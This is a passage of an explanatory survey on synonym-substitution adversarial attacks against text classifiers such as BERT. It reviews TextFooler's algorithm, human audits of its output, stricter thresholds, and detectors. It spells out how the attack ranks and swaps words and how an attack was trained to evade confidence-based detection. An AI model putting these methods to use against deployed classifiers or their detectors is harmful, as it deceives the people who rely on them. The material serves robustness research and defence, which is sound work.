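| Genetic search | Film reviews, LSTM | 8 neighbours within a distance of 0.5 | Best 4 candidates | 20% of words | 97% |
| Paraphrases and swaps | Restaurant reviews, LSTM | 15 neighbours with a similarity of at least 0.75 | 2 nats for each swap | 20% of sentences, then 20% of words | 69% |
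| HotFlip for words | Film-review sentences, CNN | Cosine above 0.8, plus grammatical rules | None | One or two words | 2% |

The last row does not prove that a strict similarity threshold stops nearly all attacks. Its threshold of 0.8 may not be stricter than the genetic attack's, which is a cosine of either 0.75 or 0.875, depending on how it is read. Ebrahimi and colleagues also do not say which embedding they used, so the two thresholds may not be comparable. The small number of swaps does not fully explain the result either, since the genetic attack succeeded on 70% of SNLI pairs with about two swaps each. The extra grammatical rules, the search method and the classifier may all have contributed.

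None of these studies systematically varied both thresholds while measuring success and text quality. That would mean keeping the classifier and search method fixed, changing one threshold at a time, and having people rate the texts at each setting. Three groups had people rate texts with swapped words, but none reported how the ratings changed with the thresholds. The 2021 comparison removed whole limits but did not report scores.

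Useful figures exist only for the cap on changed words. Alzantot and colleagues write that a looser cap would raise the success rate and lower the average quality, but give no measurements. Lei and colleagues measured the effect on success, using word swaps alone against the word-level CNN. Raising the cap from 5% to 20% of words increased their attack's success rate from 21% to 56% on restaurant reviews and from 13% to 45% on spam, but only from 40% to 45% on news. Lei and colleagues did not ask people to rate the texts at the two caps, so the expected loss of quality remained unmeasured.

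## What happened when human judgement set the thresholds?

Unlike the first groups, Morris and colleagues used people's ratings to choose an attack's thresholds and then measured how often the attack still worked. They started from TextFooler, which had higher published success rates than its predecessors, and found that people were on average unsure whether its altered texts kept their original meaning. With the new thresholds, people mostly agreed that the texts kept their meaning, but the attack's success rate against BERT fell by 71 to 88 percentage points.

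### How TextFooler works

TextFooler needs only the classifier's confidence scores. It ranks the words of a text by importance and then replaces them one at a time:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how much the classifier's scores change. It ignores very common words such as "the".
2. It takes the most important word, looks up its 50 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding, and drops any that fall below the word threshold or are a different part of speech.
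3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and drops those for which the Universal Sentence Encoder gives too low a similarity.
4. If any candidate changes the classifier's answer, it picks the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops.
5. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most lowers the correct label's score and moves on to the next word.

A word's importance is how much the correct label's score falls when the word is deleted. If the deletion changes the classifier's answer, the importance also includes the rise in the new label's score. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that a review is positive. If deleting "riveting" lowers this to 60%, the word's importance is 0.35. If deleting it lowers the confidence to 30%, the answer switches to negative, whose score rises from 5% to 70%, so the word's importance is 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.30.

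Much of the attack's effect comes from ranking the words to choose which ones to change. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the attack cut BERT's accuracy on one-sentence film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. When the program changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

The limits in the released code differ from those in the paper. The paper gives a minimum cosine of 0.7 between words, but the code used 0.5, according to a comment in TextAttack's version of the attack. An error in the code also made the sentence limit much stricter than intended. For two sentence vectors at an angle of θ radians, the similarity should have been 1 − θ/π, with a minimum of 0.5, which allows any angle up to 90 degrees. The code left out the division by π, so the rule became 1 − θ ≥ 0.5, which allows at most half a radian (about 29 degrees), equivalent to a minimum cosine of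 0.878.

Two other features make the sentence limit looser than it appears from that number. The limit moves, so a text can drift away from the original over several swaps. TextAttack's version also skips the check for texts of fewer than 15 words, including some of the one-sentence film reviews.

The table gives the results that *Is BERT Really Robust?* reports for BERT. MNLI has the same task as SNLI, but its sentence pairs come from many kinds of writing.

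| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy on originals | After-attack accuracy | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Restaurant and other reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| News topics (AG News) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Real or fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |
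| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |
| MNLI | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% |

Older classifiers did even worse. The attack cut an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB from 89.8% to 0.3%, a success rate of 99.7%, compared with the 97% that Alzantot and colleagues had reported. On SNLI, the success rate was 95.8%, compared with their 70%.

TextFooler's developers also had two native English speakers per task judge 100 altered film-review sentences and 100 altered SNLI pairs. The judges' labels for the altered and original texts agreed 92% of the time on the reviews and 85% on SNLI. Grammar ratings on the reviews fell slightly, from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5. The judges also rated each altered text as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the scores averaged 0.91 on the reviews and 0.86 on SNLI.

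The developers admitted errors in some of the altered texts. In one SNLI example, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". They also warned that changing "kid" to "girl" can alter the correct label in an entailment task, since a premise about a kid doesn't establish that the kid is a girl. But most of the altered texts looked sound on these figures.

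### The audit

Morris and colleagues checked TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. For each pairing of attack and dataset, they drew 100 successful examples and collected ten ratings per example through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differing characters highlighted. They rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues set the threshold at 4 (agree).

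Neither attack reached the threshold. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. Swaps that would lower the average are easy to find. In one favourable review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In an unfavourable one, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and BERT then classified the review as positive with 99.8% confidence.

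The genetic attack scored lower although its word threshold is stricter than TextFooler's. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler's sentence encoder caused the difference. Drift may also have contributed, because the genetic attack as first published can replace the same word several times.

LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. The wrong inflections described earlier were among the errors that increased most.

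To test non-suspicion, Morris and colleagues mixed original film-review sentences with TextFooler's altered ones and asked workers whether each was real or computer-altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the altered sentences had been indistinguishable from the originals.

| | Judged real | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 814 | 186 |
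| Altered texts | 430 | 570 |

Readers misjudged altered texts 43% of the time and wrongly suspected nearly one original in five. An attacker might accept those odds for a single review but would be less comfortable posting hundreds, because when readers called a text altered, they were right three times in four.

### Why the question matters

The developers reported a similarity score of 0.91 for film-review sentences. The audit's score for the same dataset was much lower, at 3.37 on a scale of 1 to 5, or 0.59 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The texts differed, since the developers' examples had fooled an LSTM and the audit's had fooled BERT, but Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to the question the raters were asked.

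A 20-word review with three swapped words still shares 17 words with the original, so a rater can reasonably call the two "similar" even if one swap reverses the reviewer's verdict. Asking whether the changes preserve the meaning directs the rater to the swapped words, and highlighting makes them hard to miss.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, came to the same view. They suspect that raters skip the details when comparing two long documents, so they showed only the swapped word and its surrounding text, 11 words in all. TextFooler's swaps averaged 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 7, below the neutral midpoint. However, raters can misread even a question about meaning. In the first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves a sentence's meaning, so Hauser and colleagues added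 a note that the question was not whether both words fit the same context.

Neither group asked the same people both questions about the same texts, so nobody knows how much of the gap comes from the wording. The stricter question isn't necessarily the right one either, because a review can lose some of its meaning and still keep its correct label. The audit did not ask for labels, so its average of 3.28 can't be used to work out what share of TextFooler's successes were invalid. That share probably varies by task. When the task was deciding whether two questions ask the same thing, readers in *AdvExpander* (2020) gave the correct label for only 71.5% of TextFooler's texts.

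### Choosing new thresholds

Morris and colleagues chose the word threshold first. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. They grouped the pairs by cosine similarity, in steps of 0.02, and used the average ratings to set a minimum of 0.9. TextFooler's minimum was 0.5.

The researchers kept the word threshold fixed and ran the attack with sentence thresholds of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. At each setting, they collected ten ratings for each of 100 altered texts. At 0.98, judges on average agreed that the texts kept their meaning.

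The paper's appendix describes the sentence encoder as a version of BERT trained to measure similarity, but Morris and colleagues name the Universal Sentence Encoder in the notes they published with their code. Anyone who copies the threshold needs to know which encoder was used, because a cosine of 0.98 may admit different texts under different encoders.

Rating the attack's own output was a sensible way to set the sentence threshold, because an attack that tries many texts tends to find ones the encoder misjudges. Morris (2020) uses the term "second-order adversarial examples" for texts that pass only because the model checking their validity has misjudged them (*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*). These examples were typically less common than genuine errors by the target classifier, but ratings of random sentence pairs could miss them altogether. The word threshold has no such safeguard,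 because workers rated word pairs outside any sentence.

Choosing the thresholds in this order also leaves other combinations untested. A word threshold of 0.8 with a stricter sentence threshold might have resulted in the same ratings and let more attacks succeed.

Finally, Morris and colleagues made the attack reject any swap for which LanguageTool found a new error. They kept TextFooler's search method and called the result TFAdjusted. The table compares TextFooler and TFAdjusted on BERT.

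| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved, before (1–5) | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | not rated | not rated |
| Meaning preserved, after | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | not rated | not rated |
| Texts with added grammar errors, before | 52.8% | 61.2% | 28.3% | 26.7% | 20.1% |
| Texts with added grammar errors, after | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Readers' accuracy at spotting altered texts, before | not tested | not tested | 69.2% | not tested | not tested |
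| Readers' accuracy at spotting altered texts, after | not tested | not tested | 58.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Attack success rate, before | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Attack success rate, after | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Fall in percentage points | 71.1 | 87.9 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 80.3 |

The ratings for meaning rose to about 4, although Yelp fell just short of the threshold. The zeros for grammar are weak evidence, because LanguageTool was used both to enforce the limit and to measure the result. It also misses some errors, particularly in the MR reviews, which are all in lower case with the punctuation separated from the words.

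Readers still spotted the altered texts more often than chance, but by 9 points instead of 19. Better synonyms may not be the only reason. On MR, the stricter attack typically changed 11% of the words when it succeeded, compared with 19% under TextFooler's limits, so readers had fewer odd words to notice. It also succeeded on far fewer reviews, and these may have been the ones where small changes were enough to fool the classifier.

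The "before" success rates for IMDB, Yelp and MR exactly match those calculated from the accuracies in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, so they probably come from the original experiment, with a different trained copy of BERT. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler's search and limits on MR themselves, the attack succeeded 91.1% of the time. Using that figure, the drop is 80.5 points instead of 76.0, so the finding holds but the exact size of each drop is uncertain.

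### Which limit did the most?

Morris and colleagues then removed the three new limits one at a time and kept the other two.

| Limits in force | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| No word-distance limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| No sentence limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| No grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |

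(The paper gives the MNLI result under all three limits as 14.3% here and 14.8% in its main comparison.)

The word-distance limit blocked by far the most attacks. Without it, success on IMDB was slightly higher than under TextFooler's original limits, even with a sentence threshold of 0.98. In a review of 215 words, a few bad synonyms may barely change the vector for the whole text. But length can't be the only reason, because success also recovered to 82.7% on MNLI, where the attack works on sentences of about 11 words.

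Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than two points on every dataset. The experiment measures only what each limit adds to the other two, and when the word limit has already removed most poor replacements, few ungrammatical texts remain for the checker to catch. The small increase therefore doesn't show that grammar is unimportant or that the checker would do little by itself.

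It also doesn't show what a language-model limit would do. LanguageTool applies thousands of hand-written rules, along with statistics on unusual word sequences. It uses perplexity only to catch commonly confused words and sets no threshold on how probable the whole text must be. A grammar check and a language-model limit can therefore give different results. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical but probably very unlikely under a language model. A language-model limit can also reject a rare but correct synonym that passes a grammar check.

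TextFooler had no language-model limit, so tightening its thresholds could not test one. The genetic attack had one, and its texts got lower ratings than TextFooler's in the audit, but the two attacks differed in too many other ways for this to be evidence against language-model limits. The word and sentence limits therefore account for almost all of the 71-to-88-point drop, and the effect of a comparably strict language-model limit is unknown.

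Dropping the sentence limit raised success by 18 to 31 points, but nobody rated the texts from these partial versions of the attack either, so we can't tell how many of the extra texts were good.

### Looser limits, not a better search

TextFooler had looser limits than the genetic attack. It could choose from 50 neighbours instead of 8, its word-similarity threshold was lower, and it had no cap on the share of words it changed. These differences could also explain its higher success rates, which had seemed to show that its greedy search was better than the genetic one.

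Morris and colleagues had built the TextAttack library so that researchers could change one part of an attack and keep the rest. Each attack consists of a goal, a set of limits, a source of replacement words and a search method. With this design, the team ran both searches under the same limits, attacking BERT on 1,000 MR reviews.

| Limits | Search | Success rate | Average queries | Words changed |
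|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1% | 77 | 18.9% |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 | 17.2% |
| TFAdjusted's | Greedy | 10.6% | 27 | 11.1% |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 | 11.0% |

The genetic search did slightly better under both sets of limits, so TextFooler's lead must have come from its looser limits. Changing the search moved the success rate by at most 4 points, while changing the limits moved it by more than 80. The advantage of TextFooler's search is speed. It needed about one-fortieth as many queries as the genetic search under TextFooler's own limits and less than one-hundredth as many under the strict ones.

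This comparison covers one dataset and one classifier, but a wider one had a similar result. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) also held the limits fixed and found that the genetic search usually succeeded more often than TextFooler's. Against BERT on Yelp, for example, with a minimum word cosine of 0.9, the genetic search succeeded 37.6% of the time and TextFooler's search 33.7%.

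### How firm are the thresholds?

The surveys used to set the thresholds covered only 100 texts per setting, and the workers often disagreed. For a typical text in the audit, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer on the five-point scale. Morris and colleagues write that in future they would include easy test questions and reject the work of people who fail them. The trial in which workers accepted "good" and "bad" suggests such a filter is needed.

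These problems make the exact values doubtful, but they do little to weaken the finding that TextFooler's limits were too loose. The ratings on Yelp rose by almost a full point, and careless workers would be more likely to hide a difference between two sets of texts than to create one.

The audit is also limited by its choice of models. Its main target was the smaller standard version of BERT, with 110 million parameters, so its success rates can't be carried over to today's much larger language models. Its criticism of the attacks is less dated, because researchers still use them. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests its defence against TextFooler with TextAttack's default settings, which include the word threshold of 0.5. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) still includes BERT and a word-level CNN among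 its targets. Newer attacks can also distort meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) acknowledges that judges found only 7% of its sampled texts kept their meaning.

The most serious objection to the new thresholds is that they reject many good swaps along with the bad ones. Hauser and colleagues point out that a threshold set where the average rating reaches "agree" excludes every acceptable swap below it. Suppose half the word pairs with a cosine similarity near 0.8 are good synonyms, rated 5, and the other half are poor ones, rated 2. The average is 3.5, so a rule based on averages discards them all. In their own survey, people were more likely to accept a swap as word and sentence similarity rose, but they accepted some swaps well below 0.9.

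Hauser and colleagues also ran TextFooler against BERT at several intermediate settings, using the Universal Sentence Encoder. The Yelp reviews they used had fewer than 80 words.

| Minimum word cosine | Minimum sentence cosine | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, against the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, against the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
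| 0.7 | 0.85, against the original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, against the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, against the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The largest drop in attack success came from comparing each new text with the original instead of the previous version, without changing either threshold. Success fell by 60 points on AG News and 41 on Yelp. The sentence check had almost no effect when it compared each text with the previous version. Morris and colleagues describe their own sentence limit as a comparison with the original, so part of the drop they attribute to higher thresholds may come from stopping the text from drifting away from the original in small steps.

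In the table, success was also already low at thresholds well below 0.9 and 0.98. Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than the attack papers suggest, so they agree with the general result but object to the particular thresholds. They did not have people rate the texts at each setting, which would have shown the best compromise.

*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) gives a better idea of how many meaning-preserving attacks the strict limits reject. The researchers attacked RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on film-review sentences. TextFooler succeeded on 96.4% of the sentences. Five people rated a sample of 100 successes, and from their ratings the researchers estimated that TextFooler succeeded while preserving the meaning on 41.5% of all the sentences. TFAdjusted, with the Universal Sentence Encoder as its sentence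 check, succeeded on 0.3%. The researchers call it "barely usable as an attack" and propose a better similarity measure instead of a higher threshold.

Their standard was more lenient than that of Morris and colleagues. A text passed if it averaged at least 2.5 out of 4 for similarity of meaning, and raters were told to ignore grammatical errors. The choice of encoder may also partly explain the 0.3% figure, since Morris and colleagues reached 10.6% on the same kind of review with a different encoder. Even so, the gap between 41.5% and 0.3% is too wide for lenient rating alone to explain. A low success rate under the strict thresholds shows that few adversarial texts pass them, but a classifier may still be vulnerable to many acceptable rewordings that they exclude.

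## Do texts that pass the thresholds keep their meaning and convince readers?

An altered text can stay within its limits and still fail in four ways. Its correct label may change, its meaning may change even though the label does not, it may read badly, or a reader may suspect tampering. A text can fail in one of these ways and not in another:

| Original | Altered | What survives | What fails |
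|---|---|---|---|
| "it's over 100F" | "it's over 102F" | Fluency and non-suspicion | Meaning |
| "implicit relation discovery" | "explicit relation discovery" | Fluency | Meaning |
| "The model can also be used" | "The paragon can also be used" | Roughly the meaning | Fluency |
| "turmoil in world oil market" | "turmoil in world oil marketed" | News topic and meaning | Grammar |

The temperature example comes from Roth and colleagues. The next two show how different attacks altered the same sentence in *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tested attacks on language models that review scientific papers. "Paragon" is close to one sense of "model", though it looks odd. The word "explicit" reverses the claim but looks normal. The last example comes from TFAdjusted, the attack with the strict thresholds from the previous section.

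### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) conducted the largest human audit, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, which covers all four outcomes. They ran nine attacks with default settings against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Each of 378 adults first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time. They labelled each text, rated its clarity and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four other altered texts, first alone and then beside the originals, and judged whether the meaning had survived.

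Readers gave the correct label to 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the altered ones, so the alterations lowered accuracy by about 17 points. Readers judged 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals to be computer-altered.

| Attack | Main limits | Correct label | Suspected | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | Word distance, language model, 20% of words | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
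| Kuleshov | Average word vector, language model | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Word cosine 0.5, sentence cosine 0.878 | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | None | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Sentence cosine 0.2, 40% of words | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | Sentence cosine 0.936 | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Sentence cosine 0.7 | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

FGA is Jia and colleagues' faster version of the genetic attack. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet's synonym lists. BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE take theirs from a language model trained to fill gaps in sentences. The other two attacks are IGA and PSO. Readers gave the correct label to 87.5% of IGA's texts and suspected 59.1% of them. For PSO, they gave the correct label to 63.5% and suspected 68.5%.

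FGA, Kuleshov and TextFooler, which take replacement words from neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding, preserved the label much better than the three attacks that used a gap-filling model. Such a model can fill the gap before "film" with "bad" as readily as "good", because both fit. Texts from BAE, one of those three attacks, therefore aroused less suspicion than most, but readers labelled them little better than chance. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of correct labels for FGA, IGA, Kuleshov and TextFooler, but with only about 210 judgements per attack, the study could easily have missed a loss of a few percentage points.

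The results for the language-model limit are mixed. FGA and Kuleshov both have one, but FGA's texts aroused the least suspicion of all nine attacks, while Kuleshov's aroused more than average. When Dyrmishi and colleagues told readers how many words had changed, the readers picked out 66% of Kuleshov's altered words, the highest share for any attack. FGA can change at most 20% of the words, while the sample included texts from most other attacks with up to 40% changed. Suspicion rose with the number of changes, so this cap may partly explain FGA's result. It can't be the whole explanation, because IGA has the same cap and its texts still aroused much more suspicion than FGA's.

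Readers were much more suspicious of altered texts that they found unclear. They suspected 87% of the altered texts they rated least clear but only 26% of those they rated clearest, close to the 21% for original texts.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that readers were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammatical errors, but this may be a mistake in the analysis. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors, yet the published figures look as if "yes" was counted as an error. In those figures, readers saw errors in 24% of BERT-Attack's texts, the lowest share, and 54% of CLARE's, the highest. When readers could compare the texts with the originals, the order was the opposite, and they found added errors in 55% of BERT-Attack's texts and 16% of CLARE's. If the analysis did reverse the answers, readers suspected 73% of the texts they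 thought ungrammatical and 45% of those they thought grammatical, which is much more plausible.

The suspicion rates come from a test in which half the texts were altered and readers knew that some would be. If only 1 in 100 reviews on a website were altered, and moderators flagged 60% of those and 21% of the genuine ones, only about 3% of the flagged reviews would be altered. Readers' suspicion would therefore be a poor way to catch an attacker, though it is still a useful measure of how natural the texts are.

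### From valid swaps to valid texts

Readers correctly labelled 86% of TextFooler's texts, but Hauser and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of its successful attacks preserve the meaning. The two figures measure different things, and the 4% estimate also depends on an assumption about how errors combine.

Hauser and colleagues ran four attacks against BERT on news articles and Yelp reviews. For each attack, crowd workers used the seven-point scale described earlier to rate 100 word pairs on their own and 100 swaps in context. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree").

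| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Valid swaps, in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE has by far the strictest limit on sentence similarity of the four attacks but the worst ratings, so high sentence similarity doesn't guarantee that a swap keeps the meaning. PWWS's ratings fell by more than a point when workers saw the context, as one would expect if its synonyms often fit the wrong sense of a word.

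Hauser and colleagues counted a text as valid only if every swap in it was valid. If a share q of swaps is valid and the swaps are independent, a text with i swaps is valid with probability qⁱ. For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so the probability is 24% for one swap, 6% for two and 1.4% for three. Averaged over the number of swaps in real attacks, the probability is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE.

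They expect the true shares to be even lower, because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. But the estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that swaps are valid independently of each other, and valid swaps may cluster in texts where many words have good synonyms. In the extreme case, where either all or none of a text's swaps are valid, about 24% of TextFooler's texts would be valid however many swaps they contained. The share was higher still when Herel and colleagues had people rate whole texts by a more lenient standard. The 4% figure is best read as a strict estimate of perfect paraphrases. Many of the remaining texts have lost some meaning but kept their label.

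Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the bad swaps to the lists of candidate words. They used WordNet to classify the replacements in a public collection of adversarial news texts that had fooled BERT. WordNet lists "commend" and "urge" under different senses of "recommend", and only "commend" fits the sense in "I highly recommend it". About three-quarters of PWWS's swaps used a synonym of the wrong sense, and at most a fifth used one of the right sense.

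For each word that TextFooler had replaced, they also examined the 30 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding. On average, these included 0.2 synonyms for the right sense of the word, 1.0 for a wrong sense, 1.6 other forms of the same word and 27 words with none of these relations. The list for "team", for example, includes "squad" but also "appliance", "chore" and "computer".

WordNet is a strict standard, because a word it doesn't list as a synonym may still work in a particular sentence. By this standard, only 4% of the swaps TextFooler actually made against BERT were synonyms of the original word in any of its senses, and another 5% were forms of the same word. Workers recruited by Hauser and colleagues accepted 24%, although from a somewhat different set of texts. Chiang and Lee did not have people rate the large "other" group, so their count probably overstates how many swaps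 are bad.

### Bad swaps accepted, good swaps rejected

Raising a threshold makes it accept fewer bad swaps but reject more good ones.

No threshold on word similarity can accept every good swap and reject every bad one, because a pair of words has the same cosine similarity in every sentence. "Urge" is a reasonable replacement for "recommend" in "The travel agent recommends not to travel" but a bad one in "I highly recommend it". Any threshold must accept the swap in both sentences or reject it in both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

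Bad swaps can also score higher than good ones. Suppose "films" scores 0.93 as a replacement for "film", and "movie" scores 0.88. A threshold of 0.9 accepts "films", which is the wrong word, and rejects "movie". Lowering the threshold to 0.85 accepts both, and raising it to 0.95 rejects both.

Chiang and Lee measured how well cosine similarity separates synonyms of the right sense from other kinds of replacement. Their score is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the similarity threshold varies. Precision is the share of accepted swaps that are good, and recall is the share of good swaps that the threshold accepts. A perfect separation scores 1, and they give 0.5 as the score for guessing, which is correct if the two groups are the same size.

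| Synonyms of the right sense compared with | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms of a wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The limit is very good at excluding antonyms, as counter-fitting was designed to do, but poor at excluding words that match the wrong sense of the original. Other forms of the same word tend to score higher than real synonyms, which helps explain why TFAdjusted changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" and "market" to "marketed".

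TFAdjusted used LanguageTool to catch grammatical errors. To test the checker, Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which it had found no mistakes and changed an average of 4.4 verbs per text to the wrong form. LanguageTool detected an average of one error per text. It missed the error in "IBM to hires even more new workers". In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, LanguageTool flagged errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while readers saw added errors in 40.6%.

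The sentence limit also lets through bad swaps that the word limit misses. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news texts and measured the similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, using a 15-word window. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. Even random common words usually left the similarity above roughly 0.80, while many attacks set their thresholds at 0.85 or lower. Other forms of the same word scored highest, so the sentence limit favours the same ungrammatical swaps as the word limit.

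Two other encoders, trained specifically to judge sentence similarity, separated antonyms from synonyms more clearly on average, though the one Chiang and Lee discuss in more detail still had trouble with swaps that matched the wrong sense of a word. A much larger general-purpose encoder could not reliably filter out bad swaps. A simpler way to prevent ungrammatical word forms is to forbid them, as Ebrahimi and colleagues did in HotFlip.

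### Altered texts that a program can detect

A program may still flag an altered text that people accept. *DA3* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) tested two simple signals. One is the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen label, which is usually lower for altered texts. This is probably because many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, when the wrong label may be only slightly more probable than the correct one.

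The second signal is the distance from the training data. The classifier represents each text as a vector x. If the training texts have average vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, the Mahalanobis distance is

√((x − μ) Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)ᵀ).

Unlike ordinary distance, it accounts for how much the training texts vary in each direction. A departure of a given size counts for more in a direction where those texts vary little than in one where they vary widely.

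Wang and colleagues set the cut-offs from the training data. They refer to a "99% false positive rate", but presumably mean that 99% of training texts would pass. They counted only attacks that fooled the classifier and escaped detection. The table gives results for BERT. A2T has stricter limits than TextFooler, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between words and 0.9 between sentences.

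| Task | Attack | Success rate | Success after confidence check | Success after distance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | TextFooler | 95.2% | 53.5% | 91.9% |
| Film-review sentences | A2T | 40.3% | 20.7% | 11.8% |
| Entailment | TextFooler | 98.0% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Entailment | A2T | 88.1% | 62.7% | 25.9% |

The distance check caught 71% of A2T's successful attacks on film reviews but only 3% of TextFooler's, so texts that satisfy stricter similarity limits can be easier to detect. This did not hold against RoBERTa, where the check caught only about 2% of either attack's successes on the same reviews.

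An attacker can try to avoid these signals. Wang and colleagues trained a model to produce altered texts that were close to the classifier's training data and that the classifier would mislabel confidently. On film reviews, 77% of its attacks on BERT succeeded, and the confidence check caught 30% of the successes. Without the training objective for confidence, 98% succeeded, but the check caught 52% of the successes. Three judges rated 50 pairs of texts from the full version. Grammar averaged 4.12 out of 5 for the altered texts and 4.37 for the originals, so the check could still catch texts whose grammar was only slightly worse.

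Rare words can also help detect an attack. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the original and replacement words occurred in the classifier's training data. For TextFooler, the median fell from 736 occurrences to 18 on news and from 4,240 to 19 on Yelp. Readers may still know a word well even if it is rare in the training data. BERT-Attack's replacements were much more common, with medians of 344 on news and 3,398 on Yelp, so a detector based on rare words would be less effective against it.

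### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly ask large language models to judge altered texts, because human judges are slow and embedding similarity is unreliable. Sultana and colleagues use one to check similarity inside their attack, because standard similarity scores can stay high enough to pass even when an antonym replaces an adjective. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) still guides its word-swap attack with sentence similarity, perplexity and LanguageTool, but also uses a language model to assess the finished texts' meaning and readability.

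On meaning, a language model can agree with people about as well as they agree with one another. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people and a language model judged whether 150 altered texts were equivalent to the originals. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of matching answers and pₑ the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.68 and 0.64 between the model and each person, and 0.63 between the two people. If each judge had accepted half the texts, a kappa of 0.64 would mean that they agreed on 82%.

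*D-Judge* (2026) describes a more specialised check, which uses a model trained to decide whether one text entails another. The check requires entailment in both directions because a one-way check can miss a change in meaning. In the temperature example, "over 102F" entails "over 100F", but the reverse is false. The researchers asked people whether 100 rewritten chatbot responses still gave the same amount of actionable information. The entailment check matched their answers better than embedding similarity did, but people judged that 10% of the rewrites it accepted had altered content.

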